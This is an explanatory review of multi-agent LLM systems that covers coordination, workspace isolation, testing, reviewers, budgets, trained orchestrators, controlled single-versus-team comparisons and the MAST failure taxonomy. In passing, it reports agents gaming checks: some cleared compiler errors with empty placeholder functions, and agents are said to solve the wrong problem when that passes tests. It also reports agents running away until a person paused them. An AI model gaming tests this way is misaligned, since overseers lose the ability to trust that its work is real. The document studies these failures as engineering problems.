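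Early versions used these tokens inefficiently. Some agents created 50 subagents for a simple question, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or distracted one another with updates. Human testers also noticed that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers. Anthropic dealt with most of these problems by rewriting the prompts.

### Who owns a task

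Carlini used no orchestrator. Each of his 16 agents ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the previous one ended, and the agents claimed tasks as follows:

1. An agent puts a small text file named after the task into a shared folder. This file is a lock, which marks the task as taken.
2. If two agents try to claim the same task, the version-control program git accepts the first claim, and the second agent has to choose something else.
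3. The agent does the work in its own copy of the code, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes the lock.

Cursor had less success with locks. Its agents had equal status and used one shared file to check what the others were doing and claim tasks. Some agents kept a lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Lin found that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so a forgotten lock would have held up only that task. This may explain part of the difference, but Carlini did not measure how much time his agents lost.

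Lin then removed the locks. Agents could read the shared file at any time, and the system rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the hard parts.

Separating the roles solved most of these problems. Planners study the code, create tasks, and can appoint more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Lin also tried an agent that checked quality and combined everyone's changes, but dropped it because work piled up waiting for it.

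The browser team wrote over a million lines of code, but by July Lin had concluded that the browser "fell far short of polished software". In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin also writes that the team's planners could duplicate or undo each other's work, as equal agents had. In the newer version, planners make the design decisions themselves, and no two parts of the plan may settle the same question. Agents record their decisions in shared documents that the code refers to.

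Cursor compared the two versions by having each rebuild SQLite, a common database program, from its 835-page manual. The difference was largest when xAI's Grok 4.5 filled every role.

| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes (commits) in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
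| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The earlier team looked about 70 times as productive by commit count, but most of its activity was agents colliding or repeating each other's work. Cursor changed many things between the versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ownership of decisions contributed.

### Separate workspaces and shared code

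Carlini switched off Claude Code's permission checks and ran each of 16 agents in its own container without internet access. The containers protected his computer, and giving each agent its own copy of the code kept their unfinished work separate. One agent accidentally issued a command that shut down the program running it. This ended only that agent's loop, but in a shared workspace the same command might have stopped all 16.

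The Bun repository was too large for 64 copies to fit on the disk. When Sumner first ran the agents on the whole project, they shared files, and within about two minutes they were interfering with each other. One set aside unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third discarded all unsaved work. Sumner then divided the agents among four copies of the repository, 16 to each, and told them to use git only to save specific files.

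The agents might not always follow that instruction, and Sumner wanted a stronger control for Bun's tests, some of which start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. He used a Linux feature that caps the memory and processor time available to a group of programs. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, because the caps did not cover the disk.

Separate copies only postpone conflicts until the agents combine their work. Carlini's agents resolved these conflicts themselves. Cursor's workers often overwrote the other agent's change or gave up their own, so the newer version of Cursor's system hands each conflict to an agent that wrote neither change. Workers can also flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks further changes to the file until another agent has split it up, which removes a cause of conflicts.

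### Tests as the measure of progress

An agent that works for days without a person needs another way to check its code. Carlini put most of his effort into tests, because agents will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the tests. He kept the tests' output short so it wouldn't fill the agents' limited input, and gave each agent a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so the team still covered the whole set.

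When hundreds of tests are failing, the agents can also each work on a different one. This division of work failed when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini divided the failure with the help of GCC, an established compiler that he could trust to handle Linux correctly:

1. A test program compiles most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
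2. If the resulting system works, the selected files are probably not the cause of the failure. If it doesn't, at least one of them is.
3. The program compiles some of the suspect files with GCC instead and tries again, which narrows down the fault.

Suppose the selection contains 128 files and the agents' compiler compiles one of them incorrectly. Testing half of the remaining files in each round identifies the faulty one in seven rounds. Other agents start from different selections, so they tend to find different bugs and can fix them at the same time. The method misses bugs that appear only when the agents' compiler handles two particular files together, and Carlini needed a further search to find those pairs.

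After nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build a working Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with every optimisation switched off. New features kept breaking old ones towards the end, even after Carlini had tightened the automatic tests. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. His review doesn't verify the cost or how much help the agents received.

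Sumner already had a thorough set of tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks on one platform. Because the tests were written in TypeScript, they could run unchanged against the Rust version. Before they could run, the agents had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner's workflow grouped by package and divided among them. Some agents cleared errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing useful, so Sumner had reviewers reject such workarounds.

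Every test eventually passed on all six platforms, and Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped any. Users still found bugs, and he lists 19 that the translation introduced and the team has since fixed. In one, a line that looked the same in both languages ran in every Zig build but was left out of finished Rust builds. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it contained the Rust version. This confirms Sumner's claim that Anthropic ships the code, but not his estimate that one engineer with agents did work that would have taken three engineers a year.

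Tests that the agents can't read are harder to game. In the SQLite experiment, Lin graded the code on millions of database queries without telling the agents that the tests existed. After four hours, teams using the newer version passed 73–85% of the tests, and all later reached 100%. The models had very likely seen SQLite's public source code during training, so these results are weaker evidence that agents can build an unfamiliar program from a manual. A perfect score is also little evidence that the code is well written. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both versions eventually passed every test, but the earlier one needed more than six times as much code.

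### Reviewers that did not write the code

Sumner gave each agent that wrote code at least two reviewers, reasoning that an author is biased towards getting its own work accepted. The reviewers received only the changed code and an instruction to find faults in it, not the author's reasoning. In one case they found that the new code, which compiled and looked plausible, would release memory while another library was still using it. A fourth agent then applied the corrections. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from Claude Code's classifier for a similar reason.

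Cursor varied what its reviewers could see. Some received a worker's whole record, others only the output, and others only the code base. Lin also used different models. No single arrangement caught everything, but varied reviewers can catch problems that others miss, while identical reviewers are more likely to miss the same ones. Lin considers review worth the money because it costs much less than the work it checks, but he did not publish detection rates for the different reviewers.

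### Budgets and stopping rules

Anthropic wrote effort limits into the lead agent's prompt. A simple fact needs one agent and 3–10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents. Because these limits are only instructions, controlling spending firmly still requires a cap in the harness.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Sumner's workflows had a natural end, because each one worked through a list of files, errors or failing tests. Carlini told his agents to keep going until the compiler was perfect, and his loop had no stopping condition, so a person had to stop it. Cursor's judge decides after each cycle whether to continue, but Lin acknowledged in January that agents occasionally ran for far too long. In the July tests, a person had to pause the runaway Grok team. Lin left out OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because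 it went into runaway spirals that he had no time to correct.

Cost also depends on which model does which work. Rebuilding SQLite cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything, but $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the rest. Workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second. Lin argues that only a few decisions need the strongest model, provided the planner leaves the workers little to interpret. Cheap workers can still be expensive if they use many tokens. With Fable 5 as planner, planning cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but the run cost more overall because the workers used several times as many tokens.

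### Training an orchestrator

The teams above follow roles and rules that people wrote. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide when to create subagents and what to give them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes the method as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned rewards.

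Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were earlier copies of the model that did not change during training. A correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed. If Moonshot had trained them together, it would have been hard to work out which of them deserved the reward. The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

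The last term, r_perf, measures how well the team completed the whole task. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because without this reward it tended to settle into doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the result of the whole task counts.

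Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt, but counted only critical steps, the ones that determine how long the user waits. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + most steps by any one subagent in stage t).

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to assign work, three subagents take 4, 6 and 20 steps, and the orchestrator takes one more step to combine the answers. The total is 32 steps, of which 22 are critical. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 10 steps and the critical steps fall to 12. Adding a fourth subagent that repeats five steps of another subagent's work leaves the count at 12, so this measure neither rewards nor penalises the duplication, although the user pays for the extra steps.

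On searches for many separate items, Moonshot reports that the team cut waiting time by up to 4.5 times compared with a single agent. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that were correct with the share of correct items that were found, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. In its announcement, Kimi gives the speed-up as 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps, so the figure may count steps rather than measure time. Kimi also reports an 80% cut in running time on internal tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that outsiders lack the details needed to reproduce the training.

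An independent test of K2.5 was less favourable. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models direct subagents from the same pool on 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer by themselves. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 scored 32.8 on average and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5. K2.5 was comparatively good at choosing subagents for a job, but on wide web searches it scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. Moonshot reports K2.5's gains on this kind of task. K2.5 had learned to direct copies of itself in Moonshot's own software, and the skill may not carry over to other subagents.

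Models generally did worst at combining the subagents' answers, a skill that the rewards for creating subagents and finishing subtasks don't address. Gao and colleagues also ran some of the smaller models alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, though it did better alone on two of the eight kinds of problem. Its team could call on other models, so the difference can't be attributed to dividing the work alone.

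## A controlled comparison of single agents and teams

The builders of Research, the C compiler and Cursor's browser changed models, prompts, budgets and team structure together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from having more agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that effect separately. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same prompts and tools, and aimed to give them the same amount of computation.

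The April 2026 revision of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The benchmarks were:

- Finance-Agent, with questions for an entry-level financial analyst
- BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer is spread over several web pages
- Workbench, with office tasks such as email and scheduling
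- PlanCraft, where the agent makes items in the game Minecraft
- SWE-bench Verified, with faults to repair in real software
- Terminal-Bench, with jobs to do at a command line

### Five structures and their overhead

Kim and colleagues define the structures by who may send messages to whom.

| Structure | Permitted messages | Average turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
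| Single agent | None | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Each agent sends its answer to an aggregator | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each subagent | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Decentralised | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, plus some messages between subagents | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

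Most teams had three working agents. In the independent team, an aggregator joined the three answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised team, an orchestrator divided the task, reviewed what came back and could assign more work, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised team, the agents debated for three rounds and tried to agree.

The paper describes overhead variously as messages, tokens or computation, but the percentages correspond to extra turns. For example, 27.7 turns is 285% more than 7.2. This explains why independent agents have an overhead of 58% although they never send each other messages.

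Kim and colleagues report that every structure had an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. With that budget, a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, but a hybrid team could use only about 110. A team that communicates more has less reasoning left for each step of the task.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the teams used more computation than the single agents. The appendix allows a single agent 10 iterations per task, whereas three subagents with three iterations in each of five rounds could use 45. Centralised teams also succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the results overstate the case for teams, both where they did worse than single agents and where they did better.

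Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

for n agents, which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little reasoning. Their own test of larger teams only partly supports this limit, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

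### Gains in finance and losses in crafting

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
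| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues report each result as a percentage change from the single agent's score. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher, a gain of 28 percentage points. Decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher in web browsing, which is less than three points. In PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, with losses from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones. The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, so the benefit of a team depended almost entirely on the task.

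One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent needs three turns:

1. It looks up the recipe, which calls for six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three arrangement.
2. It moves the blocks to the crafting grid.
3. It crafts the wall.

A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes no time, and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the crafting agent had useful work to do, and it also had to read the other agents' reports. The steps must be done in order, so the team could not save time by working in parallel. It used part of its budget on messages about a job that one agent could have finished almost immediately.

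Financial questions can often be usefully divided into parts. A single agent investigating a merger searched the news, then company filings, and spent five more turns exploring without covering enough ground. In a centralised team, one agent studied news and regulation, another studied the filings, and a third studied the effects on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The agent reading the filings could start without the others' findings.

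Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and suggest that teams stop helping above about 0.40. But teams did very well on Finance-Agent, which scores 0.407, and very badly on PlanCraft, which scores 0.419, so the score cannot explain the difference. The score is also partly circular, because the researchers considered the teams' results when setting it. A developer therefore still has to judge whether the parts of a task depend on one another.

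Programming does not easily fit that judgement. Kim and colleagues describe the SWE-bench tasks as divisible, yet no kind of team beat the single agent on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a much larger loss. It quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share work.

A smaller experiment mixed strong and weak models in the same team. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams did slightly better with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents than the other way round (42% against 37% with Anthropic's models). Differences of two to five points on 100 questions could be chance, but the result makes sense for web research, where the subagents do the reading. Cursor's Lin had argued that the reverse arrangement, a strong planner directing cheap workers, can work if the plans leave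 the workers little to interpret.

### Two measures of error amplification

Task-level error amplification compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

A = E_team / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks that the system fails to complete. A value above 1 means that the team fails more often.

Independent teams completed 17.0% of the PlanCraft tasks and single agents completed 56.8%. Their error rates were therefore 0.83 and 0.432, and

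A = 0.83 / 0.432 = 1.9.

For centralised teams in finance, the error rates were 0.369 and 0.651, so

A = 0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57.

Independent teams failed almost twice as often as a single agent in planning, while centralised teams failed over 40% less often than a single agent in finance. Calculated from the average success rates across all six benchmarks, amplification is about 1.2 for independent teams and close to 1 for the other three kinds.

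Kim and colleagues also report much larger figures for what they call trace-level amplification: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. They estimate these from the tokens in each run's records, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The 17.2 does not mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers. In PlanCraft that would be impossible, because the single agent's error rate is 43.2%, and a team that failed every task would have only 2.3 times that rate.

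The trace-level figures are also hard to connect with success. Kim and colleagues assigned one value to each structure and used it for every benchmark, so they can't easily separate its effect from those of other differences between structures. Once they accounted for other measures of coordination, trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success by itself. Its interaction with the single agent's score was significant and negative, meaning that higher amplification was associated with worse results where single agents already did well.

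### What a checker can achieve

An orchestrator that reviews its subagents' answers can stop a mistake before it reaches the final result. The benefit can be large when a task has many parts. Suppose a task has 10 subtasks, each with a 5% chance of error, and a single error spoils the result. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Now suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors and the team corrects them. The chance that an error survives falls to 1% for each subtask, and for the whole task it is

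1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

The calculation assumes that errors in different subtasks are independent, and that the checker is equally likely to catch each error whatever else has gone wrong. Agents built on the same model may break both assumptions. If the orchestrator misunderstands the user's question, every subagent may receive a wrong brief, and the orchestrator will then check the answers against its own misunderstanding. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a single-author preprint, therefore includes the correlation between errors in its calculation of how much a second approval can help.

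An 80% catch rate is also optimistic for the teams in this experiment. Kim and colleagues found that teams with some checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer in finance, where numerical answers are easier to verify. If a checker removed 22.7% of the errors in the example, the chance of a spoiled result would fall only from 40% to about 33%.

Orchestrators were most useful against omissions, where an agent overlooks something that it or another agent has already established. Omission rates were 15.8–25.2% in the baseline and 8.3% in centralised teams. Communication also created errors that a single agent can't make, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments. Drawing on the MAST failure categories, Kim and colleagues found that the rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Allowing subagents to write to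 each other as well as to the orchestrator therefore seems to have caused more confusion than it resolved.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that additional agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but coordinating the team still adds overhead.

They derive the threshold from an equation that predicts a system's success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and other measures. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

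0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%.

The threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The claim that adding agents helps less as the single agent improves rests on the second number, −0.236. That number is statistically significant (p = 0.004) if all 260 configurations count as independent observations. But configurations tested on the same benchmark share tasks, and after Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.105).

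They still call the threshold effect their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor after the correction. But the coefficient on that score is positive, which shows that a system tends to succeed on tasks that a single agent does well on. This would be true even if teams helped equally at every level of single-agent performance.

Kim and colleagues also tested the threshold more directly, by comparing the single agent with the best of the four teams for 16 combinations of model and benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The threshold correctly predicted whether the team would do better in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65% alone and 70% in its best team.

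Each score in this test came from only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five points and the typical margin of error is about 20 points. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing their scores also gives the teams an advantage that a developer would not have. On Terminal-Bench, six of the models scored below 45% alone, so the rule predicts that a team would help them. Centralised teams did better than the single agent with two of these models, worse with two and the same with two.

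Yang and Shi (2026) prove in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score can make the gain appear to decline as the score rises, even when it doesn't. Suppose two models both succeed 45% of the time in the long run, whether alone or in a team. On a test of 20 tasks, one gets lucky and solves 11 alone, while the other is unlucky and solves seven. Both teams solve nine. The team appears to hurt the model that scored above 45% and help the one that scored below it, as the rule predicts, although working in a team changes neither model's long-run success rate.

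Luck of this kind probably doesn't explain all 15 correct predictions. In Yang and Shi's simulation of a similar test, the rule was right 60% of the time on average when the benefit of teams did not decline, and 74% when it did. Results as good as 15 out of 16 were rare in both cases. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a "practical selection rule" and not a universal principle.

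### Choosing a structure in advance

Kim and colleagues also use their equation to choose a structure for a given model and task. They tested it by cross-validation, fitting it to some configurations and using it to predict others. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373).

Most of that predictive power came from the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. An equation with only these three variables reached an R² of 0.360. The full equation has 20 parameters instead of four, and it scores worst of the four versions on AIC, a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. The detailed measures of coordination therefore added very little to the prediction of success.

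The equation did much better at ranking structures than at predicting their scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a method that considered only the model's ability. But those configurations came from benchmarks already used in the fitting. Kim and Liu (2026) described the same figure as 87% of "unseen tasks" in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, which announced an earlier version of the paper with 180 configurations. The paper supports a narrower claim about new configurations on the same benchmarks, and acknowledges that predicting success on a completely different benchmark remains difficult.

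Kim and colleagues checked the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. The equation wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would perform best for all three.

| Model | Single agent | Hybrid team, predicted | Hybrid team, actual | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 56% | 39% | 48% (centralised and decentralised) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 56% | 44% | 50% (decentralised) |
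| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 56% | 40% | 48% (centralised) |

The equation made identical predictions for the three models because they had the same score on a general index of ability, but their scores when working alone differed by up to 11 points. The results still fit the broader idea that teams help weaker agents more. The best team gained 14 points with each Gemini model but only three with GPT-5.2. A developer could therefore learn more from testing the single agent on the actual task than from its score on a general index.

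All the models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. If the threshold holds for those models, fewer of today's tasks should benefit from a team, although developers also give them harder tasks.

### A test with customers

None of the six benchmarks involves a conversation with a user. Yang and Shi tested the threshold on τ²-bench, the suite of airline, retail and telecom tasks described earlier. In their team of agents, an orchestrator talked to the customer, another agent used the company's database and an adviser consulted the policy. They published their plan before the experiment and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

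Some combinations of model and domain were excluded because of technical faults. In 12 of the 13 that remained, the team did worse than the single agent, and in the other it did about as well. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower. In two cases the single agent had scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

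Many of these failures happened because the team ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi gave it a budget of four times the tokens a single agent needed in a fairly long conversation, shared by all three agents. With Gemini 3 Flash on the telecom tasks, success fell from 91.3% to 10.7%, and 68% of conversations used up the budget. But only a third of the conversations that ended within the budget succeeded. When they removed the limit in three cases, the team at best equalled the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

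The policy adviser did not measurably reduce forbidden or mistaken changes to the database. A checker with a narrower job can help in this setting. Yang and Shi cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which a verifier compared an agent's actions with the dialogue and raised consistent success on airline tasks by 6 to 12 points. The coded policy checks described earlier also improved airline results without dividing the agent's work.

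The team had a serious design flaw, which Yang and Shi acknowledge. The orchestrator ordered changes to the database without having descriptions of the tools, and only 25% of its orders ran exactly as written. A repair raised this to 72% in a small trial, still below the 90% their plan required, and they did not repeat the main experiment. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

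The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. In the one case where the team and the single agent were about equal, switching to the benchmark's usual customer model gave the team a 10-point advantage. Yang and Shi could not determine whether the benefit of a team declines as models improve. To avoid the statistical problem described above, they measured each model's ability on the other two domains, but the differences between domains were too large for a clear answer.

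### Comparisons at equal cost

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same total number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that passing a message along can lose information about the original but can't add any. An agent that reads another agent's summary therefore gets no more information about the source than one that reads the source itself.

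This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its input. Real models may overlook facts in a very long text, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this happens or when the teams can use more computation. Both conditions apply to Anthropic's Research feature.

The result of a comparison also depends on the single-agent baseline. A developer can ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with automatically designed teams. The teams did consistently worse, including on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, and cost up to 10 times as much. Kim and colleagues compared their teams with only one attempt by a single agent, so it is unclear whether repeated attempts would have matched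 the teams' 9.2% gain in web browsing.

*PACE* (2026) lists further comparisons with equal budgets. In one, Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models in 5,500 runs and found that debate between agents often did no better than a majority vote. This suggests that some of the benefit of decentralised teams may come from having several answers to choose from rather than from the discussion.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a tuned single agent with a tuned team of three roles. With the same number of model calls, the single agent improved by 9.7 points and the team by 11.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computation as the single agent, both scored 73.9%.

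Equal budgets don't make a comparison fair if the agents have different information. A team that searches more may do better because it has found more facts, whatever its structure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, removed this difference by switching off web search and giving five set-ups the same model, prompt template and tools. The set-ups forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. No two set-ups differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons, though 100 questions are too few to detect small effects.

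A single agent can provide some of the advantages of a team of specialised agents. A developer can write each specialist's instructions as a skill that the agent loads when needed. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that a single agent with skills came close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens. The agent began to choose the wrong skill once the skill library grew too large, especially if it contained similar skills. Grouping the skills so that the agent picked a category first reduced the problem.

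The case for teams is stronger where software can verify each part of the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct, and one version divides a proof into smaller goals for several agents. With GPT-5, giving more model calls to one such team worked better than starting a second copy of the team, up to about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked through the proof in sequence, starting again was better after about 22 calls. The experiment did not test whether the team beats a single agent at every budget, but it shows that a team can keep benefiting from extra computation when its members can build on each other's results.

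## How teams of agents fail

The comparisons so far counted how often teams succeed. Finding out why a team fails requires reading its trace, the record of everything the agents wrote and did. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read such traces and sorted the failures into 14 types. Kim and colleagues drew on this list, called MAST, to count coordination failures.

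### Labelling the traces

The traces came from seven frameworks, ready-made programs for running teams of agents. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company with a chief executive, programmers and reviewers. The teams wrote programs, solved mathematics problems and operated simulated phone apps.

Six experts worked through 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a fixed list and named the failures as they found them. Three of them then labelled the same few traces separately, discussed their disagreements, tightened the definitions and repeated the exercise on new traces. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

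κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is how often two people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed about 95% of the time. These annotators had settled the definitions together, so a newcomer using the list would probably agree with them less often.

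In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the researchers gave o1 the definitions and some examples so that it could label more traces. Its labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77. The conference version covers more than 1,600 traces, so most of its labels come from a model.

| Group | Failure type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
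| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
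| | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking nothing, or only part | 8.2% |
| | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |

### One trace from each group

In a trace from the first group, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepted moves in standard notation, such as "Ke8". The agents lost this requirement as they passed the work along, and they delivered a game that took square coordinates instead.

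In an AppWorld trace from the second group, a supervising agent had to log in to an app through another agent that handled the phone. The supervisor gave an email address as the username, but the app required a phone number. The phone agent had this requirement in its documentation but reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the task failed. One agent withheld information and the other failed to ask for it, so a single breakdown can count under two types.

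The third group includes another ChatDev chess program. The reviewing agent checked that the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess, and it approved a program whose faults appeared as soon as somebody played it.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found similar failures in their forecasting experiment. In a team that worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. On another question, agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view.

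Faulty checking is also more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, the label "checking wrongly" appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, the figures were 94% and 50%. The link is partly true by definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has checked it wrongly. But half of the successful GPT-OSS runs also had the label, which shows that a team can check badly and still get the right answer.

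### Why the shares don't apply to every team

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they add up to 100 and don't give the chance that a team will fail. Cemri and colleagues report that the frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates can't be compared with each other because each framework was tested on its own tasks.

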